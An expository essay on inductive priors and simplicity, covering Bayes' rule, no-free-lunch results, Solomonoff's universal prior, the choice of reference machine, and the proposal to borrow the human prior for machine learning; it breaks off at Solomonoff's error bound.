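# Borrowing the human preference for simple hypotheses as a prior for machine learning

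## What a prior is, and the proposal to borrow the human one

In statistics and machine learning, a prior is the set of probabilities a learner assigns to possible explanations before it sees the data. Every system that generalises from examples has a prior or something equivalent, and when examples are few, the prior largely determines the system's conclusions. Researchers usually choose one for mathematical convenience or derive it from a formal definition of simplicity. Another proposal is to take the prior from people, who learn a lot from little data and seem to favour simple explanations when they do.

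### Why data never settle the rule

Take the sequence 9, 15, 21. Most people continue it with 27, because each number is 6 more than the last. Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015), in *The Human Kernel*, set that answer beside another, 149.5, which looks absurd but also follows from rules that fit all three numbers. One such rule gives the *n*th term as

$$6n + 3 + \tfrac{245}{12}(n-1)(n-2)(n-3).$$

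For the first three terms, one of the brackets is zero, so the last part is zero too, leaving 9, 15 and 21. For the fourth term, the brackets multiply to 6, so the last part adds 122.5 to 27, giving 149.5. Replacing 245/12 with a different number can give the fourth term any other value.

ThatsMaths' *What's the Next Number?* (2022) makes the same point about sequences in general and adds a case where the obvious continuation is wrong. When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions inside the circle. Six points give at most 31 regions, not the 32 that doubling would suggest.

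A fourth term of 27 would eliminate the rule above and infinitely many others, but infinitely many remaining rules would still fit and predict different fifth terms. Chater and Vitányi, in *Simplicity* (2003), describe the same problem for a child learning grammar, since endlessly many grammars fit any finite set of sentences. Something other than fit to the data must make 27 the better guess.

### Bayes' rule

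A hypothesis is a candidate rule or process that could have produced the data. Its likelihood is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true, and its posterior is the probability the learner gives it after taking the data into account. Bayes' rule connects these quantities. For a hypothesis *H* and data *D*,

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)},$$

where *P(H)* is the prior and *P(D | H)* the likelihood. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so it drops out when one compares two of them. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes what remains as a product of odds:

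$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}.$$

The rule "start at 9 and keep adding 6" and the cubic formula both produce 9, 15, 21 with certainty. Both likelihoods are 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A learner who ends up preferring "add 6" to the cubic must have preferred it before seeing the numbers.

Many learners, including ordinary neural networks, have no explicit prior. Yet two networks of different design can fit the same examples perfectly and disagree about new ones. Inductive bias is the broader term for anything in a learner, explicit or not, that makes it prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish a restriction bias, which excludes some hypotheses, from a preference bias, which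 ranks the rest. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines has a restriction bias. A prior can impose both kinds of bias, because it ranks hypotheses by probability and excludes any with probability zero, which stay at zero whatever the data.

### The no-free-lunch result

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show by counting that a learner needs some bias to generalise. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit those observations, and an equal share of them sends 0 to each of the 19 possible values. A learner that tried to be neutral by giving every function equal probability would therefore know no more about 0 than before it saw anything. The same is true of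 every other number it hasn't seen, so it would never generalise.

David Wolpert proved a better-known version in 1996. Averaged over all possible problems of sorting items into two classes, every learner is right about exactly half of the items it has not seen. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this average counts every possible labelling of the items equally. Nearly all of those labellings have no pattern, since at most 1 string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of standard image collections so far below their raw size that they could reject, with extremely high confidence, the idea that the labels were random. On data like these, a learner with a suitable bias beats chance, and one bias may serve for many subjects. The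 theorem therefore does not show, as people often assume, that no method is better than any other on real data, or that each problem needs its own specially designed learner.

The theorem does rule out justifying a bias without any assumptions. A learner can't get around this by picking up its bias from earlier problems, because finding out which bias works is itself a learning problem, as Ebtekar and colleagues observe, and the theorem applies to it too. They extend the point to evolution with a toy example. Each creature in a population computes one fixed function, and every day the creatures that get that day's input wrong die. If the population starts with all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection here corresponds to Bayes' rule, and the starting population to the prior. They suggest that real life started from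 a population skewed toward simple functions, because molecules form simple computing circuits more readily than complicated ones.

Borrowing the human prior would give a machine learner a bias that has worked well for humans. This is a smaller goal than solving the old philosophical problem of why induction works, but it is probably the one an engineer cares about.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

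Formal accounts usually choose a bias toward simplicity, which is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis in a given language. A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In its standard form, a hypothesis whose description is *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the chance of producing that description by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. If no complete description is also the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to no more than 1, and the learner can rescale them into probabilities.

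Suppose one rule takes 10 bits to state and another takes 30, and both fit the data equally well. Their prior weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻³⁰, so the shorter rule's weight is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, times larger. Since the fit is equal, the posterior odds are also about a million to one.

That lead is large, but enough evidence can overcome it. If the longer rule correctly predicts a series of yes-or-no outcomes with certainty, while the shorter rule gives each of them a probability of one half, then each outcome halves the odds in favor of the shorter rule. After 20 outcomes the two rules are level, and after 30 the longer one leads by about a thousand to one. The head start that a simplicity prior gives the shorter rule can therefore be measured in bits, with one bit for each halving needed to cancel it.

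The size of the head start depends on the reference machine, which is the language used to write the descriptions, and this dependence is a serious issue.

### The universal prior

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff took the idea to its limit by letting every computer program count as a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the modern version. Fix a universal computer *U*, one that can run any program. The universal prior gives a string of data *x* the probability

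$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|},$$

a sum over all the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, where |*p*| is the length of the program in bits. (Strictly, the sum skips any program that merely adds bits to the end of a shorter one whose output already begins with *x*. All the others count, however long they are.) To predict the next symbol, one divides the probability of *x* followed by that symbol by the probability of *x*. Programs that have already got the data wrong contribute nothing, and among the rest the short ones dominate.

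The universal prior is attractive because it guarantees a limit on total loss, where the loss on each observation is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. On any sequence, the universal prior's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a fixed number of bits, and the number is small if that predictor has a short program.

No computer can work out these predictions, because the sum requires knowing which programs eventually print *x*. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can identify them all. A cleverer formula would not help, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence of 0s and 1s. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the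 predictor at each step and writing down a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never comes to expect it.

One can approximate the universal prior by capping the length and running time of the programs. But as Sterkenburg stresses, the approximation loses the guarantee of learning every computable pattern, which was the method's distinctive merit. Any learner that can actually be run needs a more limited bias, and the theory of the universal prior gives little help in choosing it.

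### Two sources of a preference for simplicity

A learner can end up favouring the simple explanation without starting with a prior that favours it. MacKay demonstrates this with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The popular answer is "add 4", which gives 15 and 19 as the next two numbers. But the formula −*x*³/11 + 9*x*²/11 + 23/11, where *x* is the previous number, also produces the sequence, and it gives −19.9 and 1043.8 as the next two.

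MacKay gives equal prior probability to two families of rules, arithmetic progressions and cubic formulas of this shape. A progression has two free settings, the first number and the step, and he lets each be any whole number from −50 to 50. Only one of the 101 × 101 pairs yields the data, so the probability of the data under this family is about 0.0001. The cubic family has a first number and three fractions to set, with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50. Very few of these combinations yield the data, so the probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Progressions therefore come out about forty million times more probable than cubics, even though the two families had equal prior probability.

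This penalty on the flexible family is called the Occam factor. A family's score is its likelihood averaged over all its possible settings. A flexible family can produce many different data sets, and its probabilities for them must add up to 1, so each data set gets only a small probability. For a family with one adjustable number, MacKay approximates the average as the likelihood at the best setting, multiplied by the range of settings still plausible after the data and divided by the range allowed before. If the number could lie anywhere in an interval of length 100 and the data narrow it to an interval of length 1, the likelihood at the best setting is divided by 100. Wilson and colleagues report a similar result for the sequence 9, 15, 21, where 27 is millions of times more probable than 149.5 as the next number, even at equal prior odds.

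The Occam factor appears only when a hypothesis leaves its numbers free, because otherwise there is nothing to average over. The earlier claim that only the prior separates "add 6" from the cubic still holds, since it treats each rule as a hypothesis with every number fixed. The two approaches can agree. In MacKay's example, picking out the right progression from its family takes 13.3 bits and picking out the right cubic takes 38.6. The difference is about 25 bits, and 2²⁵ is roughly his factor of forty million.

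The Occam factor can, however, strongly favor one hypothesis over another when a simplicity prior barely does. Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* gives an example with three dice, which have 6, 12 and 60 sides. Someone rolls one of them and gets a 5. The probability of that roll is 1/6, 1/12 or 1/60, depending on the die, so at equal prior odds the six-sided die has a posterior of 62.5% and the sixty-sided one about 6%. "A die with 60 sides" is hardly a longer description than "a die with 6 sides", so a simplicity prior would barely separate them, and nearly all of the difference between their posteriors would come from the Occam factor.

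*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) makes the same division, between "inductive" and "descriptive" Occam's razors. The two also differ in their support. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn note that classical learning theory has theorems connecting a small class of models with a small gap between performance on old and new data, but they find no such theorem for the shortness of a single model. Even a small class doesn't guarantee a good fit. In the example with the numbers 0 to 18, the straight-line rules form a class of 361 functions, and Ebtekar and colleagues construct an equally small class of cubics, one of which fits all three observations and sends 0 to 9.

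The distinction matters when measuring the human prior, because a person who answers 27 may have a prior that favours short rules, or may have no such prior and just be averaging over flexible families, as probability theory requires. A machine that did the averaging correctly would reproduce the Occam factor without copying anything from people, so only a preference that remains after allowing for that factor is evidence of a simplicity prior that a machine would have to borrow.

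### The proposal

The proposal is to give an artificial learner the prior that people already use. Some bias is unavoidable, and no machine can compute the universal prior, but people have a bias that works for language, physical objects and other people. Chater and Vitányi think that the mind prefers, and should prefer, the shortest description it can find, while Endress (2022), in *In defense of epicycles*, holds that formal complexity has little to do with what people find easy to learn. The proposal does not entirely depend on who is right, because if the human prior works, it may be worth copying even where it is not a preference for simplicity in any formal sense.

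The proposal to borrow the human prior has taken more than one form. Wilson and colleagues wanted to "reverse engineer" human inductive biases from people's predictions about curves and build them into statistical software. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, which grew out of work with the AI researcher Paul Christiano at OpenAI, has the larger aim of producing answers like those a person would give after learning from all the data the machine has seen. It describes itself as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

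The value of the idea depends partly on whether anyone can copy the human prior. People cannot state their priors, so extracting a prior, which means putting it into a form that works outside the person's head, requires inferring it from their judgments. An adult's judgments also reflect decades of experience, so this method recovers the prior that person brings to a new task, not the one a newborn starts with.

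It is also unclear what would count as understanding the prior. A trained network might reproduce people's guesses without revealing why people make them, and two different priors might lead to the same guesses in every experiment run so far.

Any copy of the human prior will also be rough, and in the example above a discrepancy of 20 bits shifted the odds between two rules by a factor of a million. The proposal therefore needs a reason to think an approximation is good enough.

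## Why a formal simplicity prior leaves a choice open, and how the human mind could fill it

Engineers could use a formula for simplicity instead of measuring people's priors, but all such formulas measure description length on a reference machine that someone has to choose. The theory of the universal prior works with any universal machine and gives no rule for choosing one. The human mind is one possible choice.

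### The invariance theorem

The usual defence of formal simplicity is that the choice hardly matters. Write *K*ᵤ(*x*) for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *x* on machine *U*. For any two universal machines *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The constant depends on the two machines but not on *x*. This result is called the invariance theorem. Because *U* is universal, it can run a program, called an interpreter, that runs programs written for *V*. If the interpreter takes 100 bits, a hypothesis with a 500-bit description on *V* has a description of at most 600 bits on *U*, made up of the interpreter followed by the original program. A second interpreter gives a similar limit in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

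Chater and Vitányi use this theorem in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a paper on human cognition, to discuss an object's complexity without specifying a language. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expect the constant to be small for "reasonable" universal machines.

The theorem sets no upper limit on *c*. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that any string, however complex on one universal machine, has complexity 1 on another. Such a machine is easy to design from an ordinary universal machine and a random string a million bits long. If a program begins with 1, the new machine prints that string. If it begins with 0, the new machine runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is still universal, and no description has grown by more than one bit, but the description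 of the random string has shrunk from about a million bits to one.

The difference between two machines therefore depends on what one holds fixed, as Sterkenburg explains. If the machines are fixed, the difference in bits per symbol shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed first, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. An engineer with limited data and a free choice of machine is in the second situation.

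### What the constant costs

Each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight, so a change of machine that shortens one hypothesis by 100 bits and leaves its rival's length unchanged multiplies the prior odds by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the rival also grows by 100 bits, the factor is 2²⁰⁰. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, find the same limit for a single hypothesis: if description lengths change by at most c bits, its probability can change by a factor of up to 4ᶜ once the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, and an interpreter for a real programming language is usually far longer.

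Enough evidence will undo the shift. Suppose the true rule gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on each observation, while a rival gives it 0.5 and starts with a 100-bit advantage. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of the true rule by 1.8, a gain of 0.85 bits. Each "no" multiplies them by 0.2, a loss of 2.32 bits. Since "yes" comes up nine times in ten, the average gain per observation is

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

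This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival from the true rule, a standard measure of how quickly data distinguish two rules. The true rule therefore needs about 100/0.531 ≈ 188 observations to catch up. If the true rule gave "yes" a probability of only 0.6, the average gain would be 0.029 bits and it would need about 3,440 observations.

Defenders of the universal prior answer that the differences disappear in the long run, which Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls the convergence reply. As data accumulate, any two universal priors almost always come to agree, though Sterkenburg notes that for each pair there are some sequences on which they never do. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more concrete bound. On a sequence that follows a deterministic program, the number of wrong predictions is at most the length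 of the shortest such program, so changing the machine raises this limit by at most *c*.

A hundred extra mistakes are negligible over a billion predictions, but not for a learner that has seen only 9, 15 and 21. That learner would expect 149.5 next if its language had a one-word command for the cubic formula. The human prior is attractive because people learn a lot from little data, so a long-run guarantee misses the cases that matter most here. Neth adds that the guarantee does not even extend to computable approximations of the universal prior, which need not converge on one another.

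More data may also never arrive if the learner's prior influences what it sees. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the universal prior to choose its actions. They show that a badly chosen machine can produce a "dogmatic prior", which gives great weight to worlds that permanently punish any departure from one fixed policy. The agent never departs from the policy, so it never learns that it would not have been punished.

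### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for ordinary language in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and has already been observed, or if it is blue and has not yet been observed. If every emerald observed so far is green, then every one of them is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the second implies that the next emerald will be blue.

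"Grue" is more complicated than "green" only for people who start with "green" and "blue", because they have to mention observation to define it. Let "bleen" describe things that are blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if already observed, bleen if not", so to them "green" would be the more complicated word.

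Neth applies the riddle to computer programs. In Python, a program that prints 0 forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever takes six. After ten 0s, a simplicity prior based on Python therefore favours another 0. On a machine that Neth would call "gruesome", the second program is shorter, so a prior based on that machine favours a 1. Both can run every computable rule, and Neth finds nothing in the theory of the universal prior that makes Python preferable to the gruesome machine.

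### The search for a natural machine

The gruesome machine looks rigged, and several researchers have tried to define a natural machine. Rathmanner and Hutter call a machine natural if it does not make intuitively complex strings look simple. To make this precise, they suggest requiring that the machine have a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. The machine with a million random bits built in would fail this test, because any interpreter for it would have to contain those bits.

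But there is no reference machine that everyone accepts, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that looking for the most natural one is circular. They think the problem has little practical importance because they assume that all intuitively natural machines have short interpreters for one another. Leike and Hutter object that requiring a short interpreter only moves the choice to another machine. Their own examples also suggest that this requirement would allow some harmful machines. The interpreter for the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs little more than descriptions of an ordinary machine and of the fixed policy, so it is short if the policy is simple to describe, such as "do nothing".

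In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid the circle by considering all universal machines together. He imagined jumping at random from one machine to another, with jumps more likely where the interpreter is shorter, and looked for long-run probabilities that further jumps would leave unchanged. Machines with high probabilities would then count as natural. Leike and Hutter report that no such set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to pick the machine with the shortest description, but measuring the length of a description requires a machine, and one can design a machine on which its own description is the shortest.

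### A person as the reference machine

According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015), Solomonoff found an objective candidate for the machine but rejected it because it held no prior information, which he thought the method needed. If the machine is supposed to hold prior knowledge, a human mind is an obvious choice.

In a thought experiment that shows how this could work, a computer simulates a person in an empty room with an endless notebook. The person receives instructions in English, takes as long as needed to follow them, and writes down a coded record of what an observer would see and hear. Each set of instructions is a hypothesis, and the length of its English text is its description length. The person counts as a universal computer if they can reliably follow an instruction such as "run this program on the rest of the message".

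The instruction "run the following Python program" limits how much longer a hypothesis can be in English than in Python. It has 32 characters, or 256 bits at 8 bits per character, so if the person knows Python, any hypothesis is at most 256 bits longer on the human machine. But a hypothesis can be far longer in Python than in English. English instructions can mention a jealous neighbour, while a Python program would have to build up the idea of jealousy from nothing, perhaps by simulating a brain.

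An awkward consequence is that witchcraft becomes one of the simplest hypotheses available on the human machine, much simpler than physical explanations that need pages of equations. One short English sentence is enough to state that the woman down the street is a witch and caused whatever happened.

One defence of the human machine is that witchcraft compresses ordinary data badly. A hypothesis has to account for the whole record, and the person in the room cannot work out what to write down just from being told that a witch is to blame. In a video filmed while walking through a building, each frame follows closely from the last by the rules of geometry and lighting, so a hypothesis that uses those rules gives the video a much higher probability. Even if the witch hypothesis starts 1,000 bits ahead and the physical one gains only one bit per frame, they are level after 40 seconds at 25 frames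 per second. Witchcraft does not help with noise either. No hypothesis can compress random noise, and if the data come from a simple random process, no code does better on average than the one based on that process.

However, this defence needs a lot of data. A single strange event, such as the sudden death of a cow, supplies few bits, so the witch explanation may still be favoured. People sometimes explain isolated misfortunes by blaming witches, so a faithful copy of the human prior might include the same weakness.

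A more basic objection is that an adult brain holds a posterior, not a prior. A learner that starts from an adult's conclusions and then learns from the same experience that produced them counts the evidence twice. If the experience favours one hypothesis by 8 to 1, the learner ends up with odds of 64 to 1.

New data cause no double counting, because the posterior from one set of observations is the proper prior for the next. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, someone who has drawn ten black balls in a row from an urn can treat the next draw as the eleventh in one experiment, or as the first in a new experiment with a prior that now leans towards black. Double counting arises when an artificial learner with a prior borrowed from humans trains on books and videos that record the same world those humans learned from. To avoid it, an engineer would have to know which evidence the borrowed prior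 already reflects, but people cannot list everything they have learned from.

A machine built to favour certain hypotheses will return those hypotheses. If the human machine predicts well, that is because of what people know, not because of Solomonoff's method. This matters to anyone who hopes to justify induction with the universal prior, but using what people know is the purpose of schemes like Christiano's, in which human judgment serves as the programming language.

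The value of borrowing the human prior then depends on which hypotheses human minds favour. The essay *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* treats a person's everyday concepts as a programming language, in which the concepts they need most often are the easiest to retrieve. A cook has separate concepts for boning knives and filleting knives, while most people use only "kitchen knife". A music fan and a prisoner will have different concepts and hence different priors, each suited to different surroundings, so there may be no single human prior to copy.

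The essay also argues that evolution has given everyone concepts for dealing with other people, and that these are unreliable elsewhere. Most people find Thor an easier explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but the equations are more reliable. Explaining human behaviour by what people want, however, has worked well throughout history, so a learner that has to predict people might benefit from treating such explanations as simple.

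### Pruss's argument for human language

In *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) argues that an algorithmic prior should use a language suited to human beings. He starts from a prior based on random writing, in which one picks symbols from a language at random until an end mark appears, and keeps the result only if it describes exactly one situation. The probability of a situation is the chance that a text kept this way describes it. Situations with short descriptions are therefore more likely, so a world in which all ravens are black is much more probable than one with some particular mixture of colours.

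Ideally, the basic words of the language would match the real divisions in nature. Nobody knows such a language, and Pruss thinks this is more than a practical obstacle, because finding out which concepts match nature is one of the main purposes of inductive reasoning. If the right prior already reflected the answer, people would be required to finish much of the inquiry before they began.

The current language of science is also unsuitable, at least during what the historian Thomas Kuhn called scientific revolutions. A revolutionary theory may have only a clumsy description in the old vocabulary, or none, so it would get a lower probability than it deserves. But the choice of language still has to be restricted, because otherwise one could choose a language in which only fairies have short descriptions. In practice, people have to start with an ordinary human language. Pruss holds that the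 ideal should not be far from what is practical, so he recommends a language that fits our nature as communicators.

Pruss gives two reasons to expect such a choice to lead to the truth. The first is that human nature may require people to place some trust in human nature. This explains why people might be unable to do otherwise, but it doesn't show that their trust is well placed. The second is that the trust is vindicated if a good God who loves the truth created people, which will persuade only those who share that belief. An engineer could offer the more modest reason that human ways of thinking have a good record of prediction. But that record includes the revolutions Pruss describes, in which scientists succeeded partly by replacing ordinary words with new ones, so a human language used for a prior would at least have to be able to gain new words.

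### Sterkenburg's case against a privileged prior

Sterkenburg denies that any simplicity prior is special. One problem is that every prior is a simplicity prior in some language. For any set of probabilities, there is a code that gives likelier hypotheses shorter names, with 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1024. Even a prior that favours hypotheses about fairies therefore favours simplicity in its matching code. Ebtekar and colleagues agree, and add that even universal priors can have almost any distribution over the sequences of a given length, depending on the universal machine used to define them.

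Short programs also don't explain why universal priors work. The weights of 2⁻ᴸ come from fair coin tosses, but Sterkenburg cites a theorem that other sources of randomness, such as a biased coin, yield the same class of universal priors. With a biased coin, programs of equal length can have very different weights. The guarantees depend only on every computable hypothesis having some fixed share of the prior. All universal priors have this property, so it gives no reason to prefer one machine to another.

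Advice to approximate the universal prior therefore gives almost no guidance on which predictor to use. Sterkenburg notes that for any predictor a computer can run, one can define a universal machine on which that predictor counts as an approximation. One designs the machine to run nothing else within the chosen limits on program length and running time. Anyone who recommends one approximation over another therefore needs arguments for a particular machine, and in his view these "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases".

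Sterkenburg concludes that every usable prior is a substantive assumption about the world, suitable for some situations and not for others, and that researchers should study the assumption directly. His example is a 2025 finding by Chris Mingard and colleagues that neural networks with random settings favour functions that a common compression method can shorten. He considers this a useful discovery about the networks' bias, but only a starting point, because it leaves open which kinds of data suit that bias.

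The human prior is an assumption in the same sense. Its success with language, physical objects and other people supports using it on similar problems, but gives much weaker support for using it on problems such as particle physics. Still, Sterkenburg's argument weakens the case for the formal alternative more than the case for the proposal. An engineer who chooses a formula over the human prior still makes a substantive assumption, and may find it harder to see what that assumption is.

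### Whether complexity is subjective

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, the computer engineer Wei Dai says that nobody seems able to define complexity without leaving the choice of machine open, and asks whether this makes complexity subjective. One commenter replies that every language has some bias. English favours explanations that involve minds, Turing machines favour worlds that change in discrete steps, and some other language would favour continuous mathematics.

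Özkural tries to remove the choice by making the universe the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This measure is objective, but it has the difficulty Pruss raised, since a learner would need to know a lot of physics before it could work out its prior. The measure also lacks the prior information that Solomonoff wanted.

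Another approach is to judge simplicity by what a hypothesis claims about the world rather than by its wording. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* argues that people who prefer simple theories care about how many things a theory says exist and how uniform its laws are, and that program length is at best a rough stand-in for this. It suggests a language in which hypotheses are easy to state in those terms. But a commenter points out that one can build a universal machine whose programs consist of starting conditions and causal laws, and build other machines for other views of what the world contains. Choosing between these views then still means choosing a machine.

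Ebtekar and colleagues accept the dependence and build it into the theory. They measure description length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already consult. Someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, for example, needs only the title to describe its full text, which would otherwise have to be spelled out. They prove that no predictor can do much better than the universal prior from a given vantage point unless its code contains further information about the data. The universal prior's predictions may still be inaccurate, but no realistic alternative would be much more accurate.

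On this view, an engineer does not have to choose between a computer's language and a person's. A prior that gives half its weight to each adds at most one bit to the description length of any hypothesis, compared with whichever language describes it more briefly. The learner can then use the short human description of a jealous neighbour and the short mathematical description of an electric field. But a computer must be able to run the human half, so this solution still depends on extracting that half from the human mind.

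So complexity is subjective in that it depends on a language. Once the language is fixed, though, the length of the shortest description is a fact, even if nobody can compute it. The claim that people prefer simple hypotheses is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the language in which they are simple for people, and finding that language is a task for psychology.

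## The argument that an approximate prior must be good enough

An engineer who borrows the human prior will end up with a rough copy of something that is probably rough itself. The main reason to think that this could be enough is that people already get by with it. The argument has five steps:

1. People predict the world well.
2. Data alone could not have led them to their predictions, because endlessly many hypotheses fit any data.
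3. So people have a bias that suits the world.
4. A brain is finite, so whatever it implements is at best a computable approximation of an ideal prior.
5. So at least one approximate prior is good enough.

In this argument, people are a working example of an approximate prior that is good enough, much as birds proved that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. The argument therefore does not depend on a definition of simplicity or a choice of reference machine.

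The no-free-lunch results support the claim that data alone are not enough. Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner cannot avoid needing a bias by guessing and then testing its guesses. In their example with the numbers 0 to 18, a statistician picks at random among the functions that fit the first three observations. The chosen function has one chance in 6,859 of getting three more observations right. If the statistician keeps drawing until a function passes, that function still has only one chance in 19 of being right on each remaining number. Testing removes bad guesses, but something else must make good guesses likely. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that scientists who cannot write their beliefs down as a prior supply the bias through the hypotheses they choose to test. Part of the human prior may therefore lie in which ideas occur to people.

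### Why the bias might suit the world

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine offered an evolutionary explanation. He argued that every reasonable expectation depends on a sense of similarity. People expect similar causes to have similar effects, so they need some way to tell which circumstances are similar. Even learning a word takes two such judgments. To learn "dog", a child has to notice that today's dog resembles yesterday's and that the word sounds like it did yesterday.

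In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints, Quine calls this sense of similarity one of our animal endowments. He presumes that natural selection produced it, to the extent that it fits nature's regularities and makes simple predictions succeed. An animal that sorted berries by some equivalent of "grue" would expect the next berry of a familiar poisonous kind to be safe, and would probably leave fewer descendants than its rivals.

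However, selection can only test a bias on situations that arise. In the toy population of Ebtekar and colleagues, creatures that return every number unchanged and creatures that compute a certain cubic give the same outputs for 4, 8 and 11 but different outputs for 0, so selection on the first three inputs cannot favor either kind. Similarly, our ancestors dealt with thrown stones, predators and relatives, but not with quantum particles or bond markets. The evolutionary explanation gives us reason to trust the human bias on problems like theirs, but little reason to trust it on others.

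Even on the problems our ancestors faced, natural selection favoured survival, not accuracy as such. An animal that mistakes a stick for a snake loses a moment, but the opposite mistake can kill it, so a bias towards seeing snakes can spread even though it usually produces false alarms.

Quine thought that the inborn sense of similarity changes as a person grows up, splits into several senses, and eventually gives way to standards of similarity that come from scientific theory. He describes this as a move away from "the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity". If he is right, people came to understand the less familiar parts of the world partly by overriding the bias that evolution gave them.

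### How much error a prior can tolerate

People manage with an approximate prior. To conclude that an approximation is also good enough for a machine, we need some assurance that small errors in a prior do not ruin its predictions. A short mathematical argument provides part of that assurance.

Let *Q* be a good prior and *P* a rough version of it. Suppose there is a fixed positive number *w* such that, for every data sequence *x*,

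$$P(x) \ge w\,Q(x).$$

The probabilities a predictor gives to successive observations multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so *P*'s total loss on *x* is −log₂ *P*(*x*) bits. The difference between the two predictors is then

$$\text{loss}_P(x) - \text{loss}_Q(x) = \log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

Sterkenburg proves the dominance bound for any prior *P* that is a weighted mixture of predictors. If a predictor *Q* has weight *w* in the mixture, then *Q* alone contributes *wQ*(*x*) to the probability that *P* assigns to a sequence *x*, and the other predictors can only add to that. If *w* is 2⁻⁵⁰, *P* therefore loses at most 50 bits more than *Q*, whether the sequence contains a hundred observations or a hundred billion.

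Fifty bits is the loss from giving even odds on 50 yes-or-no questions. If *Q* predicts every outcome with certainty and is always right, *P* can favour the wrong answer at most 50 times, since each mistake adds at least one bit of loss. Over a million observations, the extra loss averages at most 0.00005 bits per observation.

The bound also applies to errors in the weights of hypotheses. If a copy of a prior gives every hypothesis at least a thousandth of its original weight, the inequality holds with *w* = 1/1000, and the copy's loss is at most 10 bits higher. Even making the true rule a million times too improbable adds only about 20 bits.

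However, the bound limits the total loss, not when it occurs. All 50 bits could be lost on a single prediction, if *P* gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to something that then happens. They could also be lost on the first few observations, which matter most to a learner with little data.

The bound also doesn't cover small errors that recur in every prediction, because the total loss eventually exceeds what any fixed *w* allows. If a copy keeps giving the actual outcome 1% less probability than the original does, it loses an extra 0.0145 bits each time, or about 14,500 bits over a million observations. A copy can therefore be quite wrong about how plausible each hypothesis is initially, but it has to be accurate about what each hypothesis predicts and how to update on the results.

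### Solomonoff's error bound

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a related result about how far the universal prior's predictions can be from the true probabilities. Suppose that a computable random process *μ* generates the data, and that the shortest program for *μ* is *K*(*μ*) bits long. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* gives the bound, which for yes-or-no data amounts to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x_t}\big(M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1).$$

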